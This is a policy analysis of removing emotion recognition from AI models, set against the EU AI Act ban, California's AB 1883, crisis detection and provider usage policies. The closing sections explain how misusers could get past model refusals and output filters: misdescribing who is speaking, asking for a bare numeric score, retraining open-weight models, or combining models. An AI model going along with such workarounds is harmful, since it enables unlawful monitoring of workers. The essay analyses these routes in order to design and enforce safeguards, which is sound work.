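The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. The medical exception covers only medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An employer may not monitor general stress levels or look for burnout and depression, even to help staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, so a shop cannot rely on it to detect theft by staff. Any use must be strictly necessary and limited in duration and in the number of people it covers, and the employer must first consider whether something less intrusive would work. The Commission suggests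 a written expert opinion as one safeguard. Member States may set stricter rules and forbid even medical uses at work.

An employer may measure the anxiety of a worker who handles dangerous chemicals if her stress poses a specific danger, but it may not use the results to judge her performance. It may not measure the anxiety of her colleague in accounts. Removing a model's ability to detect anxiety would protect the colleague from unlawful monitoring, but it would also prevent the employer from using the model to keep the chemical worker safe.

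### One recording, two voices

In the call centre, the lawful product warns an agent that a caller is getting angry, so that she can prepare or pass the call on. EU transparency rules have required the company to tell callers about it since 2 August 2026. If the recording is a single audio stream with both voices in it, the classifier scores both in the same way. Removing its ability to recognise emotion would therefore stop the supervisor from scoring the agent, but the agent would also lose her warning.

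The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes, in its instalment on emotion recognition, that the guidelines contain little about such mixed cases. The nearest parallel is a stadium system that looks for aggressive behaviour and also captures the security staff. The Commission accepts that some of this is unavoidable and puts such systems outside the ban because their main aim is not to assess employees. The stadium must still try to avoid screening its staff and make sure that any screening does not harm them. A call centre could make the same argument if its product picked up stray seconds of an agent's voice, but not if it scored both sides of every call.

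The most direct way to restore the legal distinction is to separate the speakers. Many telephone systems can record each side of a call on its own channel, so the vendor could accept only the caller's channel. If the voices are mixed, software has to work out who spoke when, and it makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, if agents spoke for 50 hours a day and the software attributed 4% of that to callers, two hours of agents' speech would still reach the classifier. This might be tolerable if nobody could link the resulting scores to an agent, but the company knows who took each call.

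Separation is cheap and preserves the warning about angry callers, but it blocks a lawful use, the analysis of agents' own voices for their personal training. It also does little to stop a company that controls its telephone system, because the company can swap the channels. The vendor could register every agent's voice and refuse to score it, but it would then hold a voiceprint of each worker. Even perfect separation would let a supervisor rank agents by how angry their callers become. The ban on emotion recognition would probably not cover this ranking, because it relies only on inferences about callers' emotions.

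A developer could instead sell two versions of a model, one with emotion recognition and one without, but it would have to train, test and update both. The restricted version could suit schools, which would lose little because they seldom have a lawful reason to infer students' emotions. Selling two versions does not help in the call centre, which has a lawful reason to buy the full version and could then use it on its agents.

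Granting access customer by customer has the same weakness, though it costs less because the provider keeps one model and switches the function on for approved accounts. Microsoft did something similar in 2022, when it made customers apply to use its face recognition. The capability stays in place, and the restriction works only as well as the provider's checks on its customers. It also favours companies, which have staff to fill in applications, over disabled people who want help immediately.

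Some lawful uses may disappear from general-purpose products even if nobody alters a model. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) warns that, under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk unless its documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties from December 2027 has a reason to exclude all emotion recognition from faces and voices, including the call centre's warning about callers. Customers who follow their contracts would then already have lost these uses, so removal would take less from them than it seems to.

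### Aids for autistic, blind and deaf people

The European Commission says the medical exception covers systems that help autistic employees and students, and systems that improve access for blind or deaf people. It adds that such systems could help these users understand their colleagues' emotions. The aid would infer workers' emotions at work, which the ban normally forbids. A model makes the same inference whether an autistic employee asks how her manager is feeling or the manager asks about her.

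It is unclear whether such an aid needs a CE mark. If it does, an employee could not rely on the exception when she uses an ordinary chatbot, so removing emotion recognition from the chatbot would not take away anything she could lawfully use at work. The ban does not apply outside work and education, so there she would lose a lawful use.

Removing AI's ability to infer emotions from faces and voices would affect these groups differently. A blind user could still learn that the person across from them is frowning, and a deaf user could still read in a caption that someone had raised their voice. Both could draw their own conclusions. An autistic user may already have seen the frown and want to know what it probably means, but the system would no longer provide that interpretation.

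The evidence that such aids help is promising but limited. Superpower Glass is a learning aid for autistic children that runs emotion recognition on Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. In *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, 14 families used it at home for 4 to 19 weeks. The children scored better on a measure of social difficulties and a test of recognising emotions, and 12 families noticed more eye contact. But the study had no control group, so the children may have improved for other reasons, such as growing older or getting more attention from their parents.

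Children who had the glasses for longer did not improve significantly more. The researchers suggest that the system may have worked equally well regardless of how long children had it. The same result would appear if the glasses had no effect, and with only 14 families, a real relationship between length of use and improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

*Toward Continuous Social Phenotyping* also complicates the assumption that autistic children need help reading faces. It compared how 16 autistic children and 17 others identified emotions in standardised faces on a screen. The two groups' patterns of answers differed noticeably, but the paper cites an earlier analysis of the same experiment that found only subtle differences in accuracy. An aid could still help, because following a conversation in which expressions come and go is harder than naming the emotion in a clear photograph.

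Other studies examined whether people would use such devices. *Second Version of Google Glass as a Wearable Socio-Affective Aid* (Sahin, Keshav and colleagues, 2018) reported high usability among autistic children and a favourable view of using the glasses at school. An EU school that required such glasses would now need the medical exception. There is less research on this device for blind people. *Using Google Glass in Nonsurgical Medical Settings*, a review of 21 studies, included five on people with visual impairments, only one of which concerned nonverbal social cues. The others dealt with tasks such as magnifying text and navigating buildings.

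### Recognising a user in distress

Removing a model's understanding of emotion in text would go further than the EU ban, which does not cover written text. It would also weaken one of the model's most important protective uses, recognizing when someone may be at risk of suicide. OpenAI has reported that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intentions or plans to ChatGPT, according to *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk.

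All twelve American state laws on companion chatbots require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. New York prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for such detection and referral (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

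California requires a chatbot operator to detect suicidal thoughts in a user's messages, while AB 1883 forbids an employer to infer an employee's emotional state with a surveillance tool. The chatbot and the surveillance tool may run on the same general-purpose model. If the model's developer removed everything to do with emotion, the employer would find it harder to break AB 1883, but the chatbot operator would also find it harder to detect suicidal thoughts as the law requires.

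China's draft rules for human-like chatbots proposed a broader duty. Providers would have had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, and intervene in cases of "extreme emotions or addiction", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

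Suicidal ideation is not an emotion, so software can detect a user's statement that he plans to kill himself without inferring that he is sad. Removing a few emotion labels might therefore leave such detection intact. Understanding emotion matters more when the user only hints. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test message from someone who had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Models already miss some hints like this, and weakening their understanding of despair would probably make them miss more.

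Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, measured recognition separately from what a model does next. They tested 25 models on 718 written conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages, and revised and added to lists of what a good reply should do, giving each requirement a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models then judged whether each reply met each requirement. The score for a reply is

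score = total weight of the requirements it meets / total weight of all its requirements

If the weights were 20, 15 and 5, a reply that met only the first and last requirements would score 25/40, or 62.5%. The median model scored 71.4% overall and the best 88.4%. The median score was 82.5% for recognising the crisis but 46.0% for calming the situation. When models met every requirement for recognising a crisis, they still missed at least one for directing the user to help in 35.3% of conversations. In most of those conversations they did offer some route to a human, but in 5.5% they offered none.

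The weakest model shows what can happen when recognition is poor, although a supporter of removal could answer that recognition is not what most needs improving. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the recognition requirements and had the lowest overall score, 41.2%. Rein and colleagues found that its shortfall was concentrated in recognition. Llama differs from the other models in many ways, so its results do not test the effect of removal. Still, a model is unlikely to respond well to a crisis it has not detected.

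A model can notice a crisis and still give an unsafe reply. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) used a test set of 2,046 examples and rated models' replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). It found that a "non-negligible proportion" of replies were inappropriate or harmful, especially when users mentioned self-harm or suicide.

A provider could remove emotion recognition from the main model and attach a separate program that only looks for signs of crisis. That might satisfy the duty to refer users to help. It would not help the main model calm someone down, which most models already do poorly, and a crude detector would raise false alarms. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, warns in its instructions for an AI judge that being flagged is "jarring and distressing" for someone who isn't suicidal.

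Narrow removal, limited to faces and voices, would not affect this text-based recognition if it worked as intended. It could still harm a user who tells an AI companion by phone that he is fine while crying. It could also disable voice monitors that analyse emergency calls, which the European Commission treats as outside the ban. *DistressBench* covers only written conversations, so it does not measure how many crises a model would miss if it could not interpret tone of voice.

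### The reply from supporters of removal

Supporters of removal can answer that some of these benefits are unproven or legally doubtful. The AI Act does not ban the call centre's warning about angry callers, but data protection law still applies to it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority found in the 2022 Budapest Bank case that the bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings. Other companies may be able to justify such analysis, but a developer need not assume that every use outside the ban is lawful.

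Crisis detection also has legal problems. An operator has to analyse and keep sensitive conversations, and what it infers about a user's mental health may be protected data under laws such as Washington's. Hanson knows of no highly accurate, universally validated method that works at scale outside strict clinical settings. These are good reasons to limit what operators store and whom they tell, but weaker reasons to make the model worse at understanding the user, because the model can reply with care without anyone keeping a record of their mood.

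Exceptions also invite abuse, as rights groups have warned. The Commission's narrow interpretation makes this harder in principle, but a manager who receives anxiety readings from the chemical plant can still be influenced by them at the next appraisal. This could not happen if the model were unable to produce the readings.

The best way to preserve medical uses is to limit emotion recognition from faces and voices to certified specialist devices, such as glasses for autistic people, and remove it from general-purpose models. This fits the Commission's emphasis on CE-marked devices. It also resembles the 2021 proposal by the EU's data protection bodies to ban inferring emotions in general, with exceptions for well-specified uses in health and research. But disabled people would have to find and pay for a separate product when a phone might have been enough, and manufacturers may not want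 to certify one for a small market.

Specialist tools are a poor substitute in a crisis, because people disclose suicidal thoughts to whatever chatbot they are already using. A developer who wanted to remove emotion recognition without too much harm to lawful and protective uses would therefore have to leave the general-purpose model able to understand emotion in text. The developer would also have to accept that some vendors will keep selling specialist products that recognise emotion in faces and voices. The call centre could buy one to warn its agents about angry callers, and the supervisor would again have software that could score the agents.

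## Which approach can be enforced and checked

Once the call centre has software that can score its agents, only rules can keep the supervisor from using it. The provider can enforce its own rules by closing the customer's account, and a public authority can fine the employer, but both have to find out about the scoring first.

### What providers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, come closest to the EU ban. They forbid users to infer anyone's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety needs. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the same two exceptions but applies in every setting. It forbids customers to build or support "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions.

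The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers also applies everywhere. It prohibits inferring emotional states from people's "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics", such as facial expressions and speech patterns, and this clause has no exception for medicine or safety. But it lets customers detect the position of a person's mouth, such as a smile or a frown, much as EU law does.

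Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention emotions. It forbids breaking the law and monitoring people without their consent. It also forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, unless a human supervises them.

On a plain reading, the four policies treat the call centre's possible uses as follows:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google |
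|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring agents' moods from recordings | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the agents agreed | Forbidden | Forbidden if illegal or without consent |
| Scoring agents' moods from chat messages | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the agents agreed | Probably not covered | Forbidden if illegal or without consent |
| Warning agents about angry callers | Unclear | Forbidden unless the callers agreed | Forbidden | Forbidden if illegal or without consent |

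It is unclear whether OpenAI's clause covers people who phone a call centre, because the call centre is a workplace but the callers do not work there. The clause is stricter than the EU ban in one respect, since it applies even when no biometric data is used. An employer in the EU that has an OpenAI model judge workers' moods from their emails would break its contract with OpenAI but probably not the AI Act. The contract also applies in countries that have no ban.

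Microsoft's clause forbids the warning about angry callers, so a call centre that obeys its contract loses it, just as it would if Microsoft had removed the capability. But Microsoft could restore the warning by changing a sentence in the clause, without training a new model.

Anthropic's policy allows analysis "that individuals have agreed to", and gives as examples fraud checks on a bank account and consumer apps that a user has opted into. An employer could try to rely on this by having new agents sign a consent form, but an agent who needs the job can hardly refuse. The EU ban has no exception for consent, so the employer would still break the law there, and Anthropic's policy separately forbids illegal uses.

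### What a provider can see

A provider usually begins with software that scans customers' requests and the model's replies. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated systems that check use of its Gemini models for violations such as hate speech, harassment, and sexually explicit or dangerous content. Staff may then examine projects that repeatedly look suspicious. Anthropic also monitors use, and may warn a customer, slow its access, or suspend or close its account. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

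A request to rate a speaker's irritation looks the same whether the speaker is an agent or a caller, whereas hate speech is often visible in the text itself. An employer might reveal the purpose by writing "for the agent's performance review", but a careful one would leave that out or claim that the speaker is a customer.

Even a fairly accurate detector of unlawful use would produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 100,000 requests a day to judge someone's mood, and 1,000 of them are unlawful attempts to score workers. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 5,750 requests, of which only 800 are unlawful. To identify those 800, the provider's staff might have to listen to the calls, which would expose workers to more strangers even though the ban is meant to protect their privacy.

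Providers can detect banned uses more easily from patterns of requests than from single requests. An account that submits thousands of recordings every night with the same instruction, each labelled with an employee number, is easy to recognise. But the provider may know only the account of a software vendor that serves hundreds of employers. OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before they give others direct access to its models, but companies that only build the models into their own applications are exempt.

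None of the four policies includes the number of customers the company has sanctioned for inferring emotions, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has ever lost an account for violating the clauses.

Burger King's trial of AI headsets shows how hard the policies can be to apply. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reported in February that the headsets recite recipes, warn managers when stocks run low and track how friendly employees are to customers. According to HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*, about 500 restaurants were testing the assistant. The company had trained it to detect phrases such as "please" and "thank you", and managers could ask how their restaurant scored on friendliness.

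Counting polite phrases is not emotion recognition, and a score for a whole restaurant doesn't measure any one worker's feelings. But Burger King's chief digital officer said the company was also working on ways to capture the tone of conversations. If the assistant judged whether an employee sounded cheerful or annoyed, this would look much more like the inference that OpenAI forbids. Burger King could reply that friendliness is a behavior, not an emotion. To decide whether the use was forbidden, OpenAI would have to know what the software measured and about whom.

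### Fines and penalties

Unlike a provider, an authority can demand documents and punish an employer that has no contract with the provider. The AI Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

The Future of Privacy Forum found no fines or orders under Article 5(1)(f) in early 2026, and none seem to have become public since, so these penalties have not been publicly tested.

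California's penalties are far smaller. An employer may have to pay up to $500 for each violation of AB 1883, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg calls "modest on its own". The law does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a call centre scores every call, and its 200 agents each take 40 calls a day. The maximum penalty for one day would be $100,000 if each agent counts as one violation, but $4 million if each call does. The state can also ask a court to stop the practice and to award punitive damages and legal costs.

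The text that CalMatters reproduces gives enforcement mainly to the Labor Commissioner, who is in charge of California's employment laws and can investigate, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can also enforce the law. Earlier versions required the commissioner to act, but the final one only allows the commissioner to.

Earlier versions of the bill allowed an employee to bring a civil action, but amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed this right, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Section 1582(d)(2) of the enacted law still lists "an employee" among those who may recover the penalty, and a worker could cite these words to argue that she may sue. However, the subsection on court actions mentions only those brought by the commissioner or a prosecutor, so she can probably receive a penalty but not start a case under AB 1883 itself.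 She might try the Private Attorneys General Act, a separate Californian law that lets workers sue for some labour penalties on the state's behalf.

Senate Bill 947, which Governor Newsom also signed that day, may make misuse easier to discover. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), it forbids employers to discipline or dismiss workers based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with supporting information. A supervisor who punished an agent because of her mood score would therefore need other evidence, which the agent's lawyer could ask to see.

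### The Budapest Bank case

The clearest example of enforcement in Europe predates the AI Act. Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH) decided a case against Budapest Bank under the GDPR on 8 February 2022. According to NAIH's summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (EDPB, 2022), it had learned during a different procedure that the bank was automatically analysing customer service calls. The bank had not clearly told customers about the analysis, so NAIH opened an investigation in 2021 without waiting for a complaint.

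The bank recorded all its customer service calls, and every night a program searched the new ones for keywords and guessed each customer's emotional state. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) adds that the program measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. The program then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the list to decide whom to call back. The bank kept the results and the recordings for 45 days.

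The bank also used the software on its own staff. According to Lewis Silkin, it analysed employees' voices to measure their performance, without any safeguards for them. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* likewise reports that the bank used the results to rate the quality of work and make its call handlers more efficient. The same program was thus used to find unhappy customers and to assess employees, two purposes that the AI Act now treats very differently.

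The bank's defences did not persuade the authority:

- The bank said that the system stored no identifiable personal data. But each call had a unique number that could lead back to the customer.
- Its own impact assessment said that no automated decisions would take place. NAIH found that the ranking influenced the employees who made the decisions, and counted this as automated decision-making. Lewis Silkin thinks this stretches the GDPR, which speaks of decisions based solely on automated processing.
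- The bank admitted that it had not told customers about the AI, and explained that doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long.

The impact assessment also harmed the bank's case because it identified the analysis as a high risk to people's rights but contained no real way to reduce that risk. Customers had no technical means of objecting, and the bank knew this when it planned the system. NAIH found violations of many GDPR provisions, including Article 25 on data protection by design.

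NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 at the exchange rate in the authority's summary. CMS's 2025 survey of GDPR enforcement still listed this as the highest such fine in Hungary. NAIH also ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotional states, and allowed it to continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with the GDPR. It told the bank to process only the employee data necessary for its purpose and to inform employees properly.

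Accounts of the order differ slightly. CEE Legal Matters' *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* also reports that the bank had to stop analysing emotions, but Lewis Silkin suggests the bank could have resumed if it had defined the data properly, produced a valid impact assessment and found a legal basis. CMS notes that NAIH did not rule AI analysis of recorded calls unlawful in itself and hinted that only informed, freely given consent could justify it.

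The authority built this case on the bank's privacy notice, impact assessment, stored results and stated purposes, without testing what the software could do. It doubted that the technology was good enough for the bank's aims, but treated this as a reason to find the analysis disproportionate rather than to excuse the bank. The order told the bank what to do with the recordings and did not require changes to the software.

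The case also shows why a rule on use is hard to enforce. The period under investigation ran from May 2018 to September 2021. Callers could not complain about the software because nobody had told them about it, and NAIH discovered the analysis only by chance, while looking into something else.

### Monitoring since the EU ban

There is good evidence that companies still want to monitor workers' moods, but little evidence of how many do. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reported in August that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor employees in some way, citing the consulting firm Gartner. This figure includes tracking locations, logging keystrokes and taking screenshots, so it doesn't show how many companies measure emotions. The Irish Times also found patent records that show interest in workers' emotions at Microsoft,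 Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, but a company can patent a product without building or using it.

MorphCast, which sells emotion AI, moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area in response to the EU's ban, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. The AI Act still applies to MorphCast if it places a banned product on the EU market. California's new law does not bind sellers, so the company could still sell mood-scoring software from there. The Decoder also cites an estimate that the world market for emotion AI will triple to $9 billion by 2030.

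The products include wearable devices as well as call-centre software. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes smart earbuds, chest straps, and headbands built into hard hats. They measure signals such as heart rate, breathing and the skin's response to sweat. The paper also says recruitment is among the uses people mention most often, which matters in California because AB 1883 does not seem to protect job applicants.

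None of this proves that employers in the EU are breaking the ban, but the lack of fines could mean that violations haven't been noticed. Budapest Bank's customers and the authority could both have taken longer to notice the bank's analysis.

### Four cases compared

Removal and usage policies work differently for hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, than for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The table assumes that developers of general-purpose models remove emotion recognition but specialist vendors do not.

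| Case | What removal stops | What a usage policy stops |
|---|---|---|
| Careless employer using a hosted model | Useful mood scores, if removal works; the model may still guess | Scoring by those who read the terms or respond to a warning |
| Willing employer using a hosted model | The direct request, but not combining descriptions from one model with another's judgment | Scoring that the provider detects, until the employer finds another provider |
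| Employer running an open-weight model | Immediate use, until the employer retrains the model or finds an older one | Very little, because the developer cannot see the use |
| Vendor selling a purpose-built classifier | Nothing | Nothing, unless the vendor's product runs on a provider's model |

The careless employer is a supervisor who uploads a call out of curiosity and does not know that the law forbids emotion recognition at work. Removal would stop her from getting a reliable answer, but a message from the chatbot explaining the ban would also prevent this mistake, without any change to the model's abilities.

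Removal has an advantage against employers that knowingly break the rule, because it does not depend on catching them. They could get around removal by combining two models, but that would take some effort and reduce accuracy somewhat, and many might not bother. A usage policy offers less protection, since these employers can disguise agents as callers and risk little more than losing their accounts.

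With an open-weight model, both approaches are weak. The licence can forbid mood scoring, but the developer can't monitor use because it doesn't receive the requests. Removal lasts only until the employer finds a copy that others have already retrained, or someone who can retrain the model.

Removing emotion recognition from general-purpose models doesn't stop a vendor from training its own classifier. An employer that wants to score its agents can buy that specialist product, which may be easier to use than a chatbot. The EU ban covers both the vendor and the employer, while California's law covers only the employer. A public rule is the only one of these tools that works against specialist products, unless lawmakers also require their vendors to remove the capability.

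### What an inspector can check

To verify that emotion recognition has been removed from a model, an inspector would have to show that no reasonable effort can recover it. Even if every prompt, probe and retraining run she tries fails, a better one might succeed. She would also have to repeat the work whenever the provider released a new version.

One advantage of testing models is that a single thorough test covers every customer that uses that version. A test may also save inspectors time when a product has a narrow function. For example, if a door camera's software returns only "open" or "stay shut", and the employer keeps no images, the inspector can probably move on to other systems.

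But proof that one model cannot recognise emotions says little about the employer, who may have three other programs. An inspector who wants to know whether the call centre broke the law could instead follow the data:

1. The contract and invoices show which products the company bought and which functions it paid for.
2. The settings show whether the software receives the callers' channel, the agents' channel or both.
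3. The logs show which recordings it analysed and who looked at the results.
4. If the scores carry agents' names or staff numbers, the inspector can compare them with appraisals, bonuses and warnings.

With a general-purpose model, the saved instructions may be the best evidence. A stored prompt for assessing each agent's irritation is hard to explain as customer service. The inspector can also interview the agents and the supervisor, and testing a model can't replace those interviews.

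These records can disappear or mislead. Budapest Bank's software kept its results for only 45 days, so an inspector who arrived two months after the last analysis would have found no scores, but might still have found the contract and the impact assessment. A supervisor who uploads calls to a private chatbot account leaves no trace in the company's systems. An employer can also include the mood score in a general "quality" score, and the inspector then has to ask the vendor what went into it.

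It is still easier to check whether an employer has used emotion recognition than whether an AI system lacks the ability, because a few documents can show whether a particular company scored the emotions of a particular group of workers. It is harder to know which companies to investigate. Authorities could make surprise inspections, or require employers to tell workers which software analyses their calls so that workers can complain.

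### Refusals, filters, switches and verified access

Providers can also make misuse harder without removing the capability. The most familiar method is to train a model to refuse. When a supervisor asks how irritated an agent sounds, the model declines to judge a worker's emotions. An inspector can check this more easily than removal, because she only has to test the model on a reasonable set of requests. But the supervisor can say that the speaker is a caller, and somebody who runs an open-weight model can train the refusal away. If the model refuses all such questions, lying about the speaker no longer works, but the model also can't give the warning about callers.

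An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's reply before the customer sees it. It could block sentences such as "the agent sounds angry" and leave transcripts alone. The provider can update a filter in a day and switch it off for an approved medical customer, but can't do either with removal. Anthropic already uses real-time safeguards that may block certain outputs, though it does not state in its policy whether they cover emotion recognition. Filters have trouble with indirect answers. If a supervisor asks the model to rate an emotion from 0 to 10 and reply with only the number, the reply may be just "7", so the filter has to check the request as well. An employer that runs the model itself can leave the filter out.

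Specialist vendors have the simpler option of shipping their product with emotion recognition switched off, so that the customer has to turn it on and state what it is for. This stops accidental use. It also creates evidence, since the software can record who changed the setting and when, and a supervisor could no longer claim that she had not noticed the function. General-purpose models have no such switch, but a provider could do something similar by applying a filter to every account until a customer asks for an exemption.

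The provider could check the customer's purpose before granting an exemption. The companies already do this in other areas. Microsoft offers some services only to customers who have registered and been approved, and Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to its policies for one use under written conditions. It used to check customers more widely by requiring them to register their applications, but it replaced this requirement with monitoring in November 2022.

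Checking a purpose is harder than checking an identity. Anthropic can require some users to submit an identity document and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, but a supervisor's passport does not show whose calls she plans to analyse. For evidence of the use itself, a provider could ask a call centre to show that its telephone system sends only the callers' side of each call, and ask the maker of glasses for autistic people for the product's CE mark. It would have to check again from time to time, because the call centre can change its settings the day after approval. If the contract let authorities see the company's application, an inspector could compare what the company promised with what its logs recorded.
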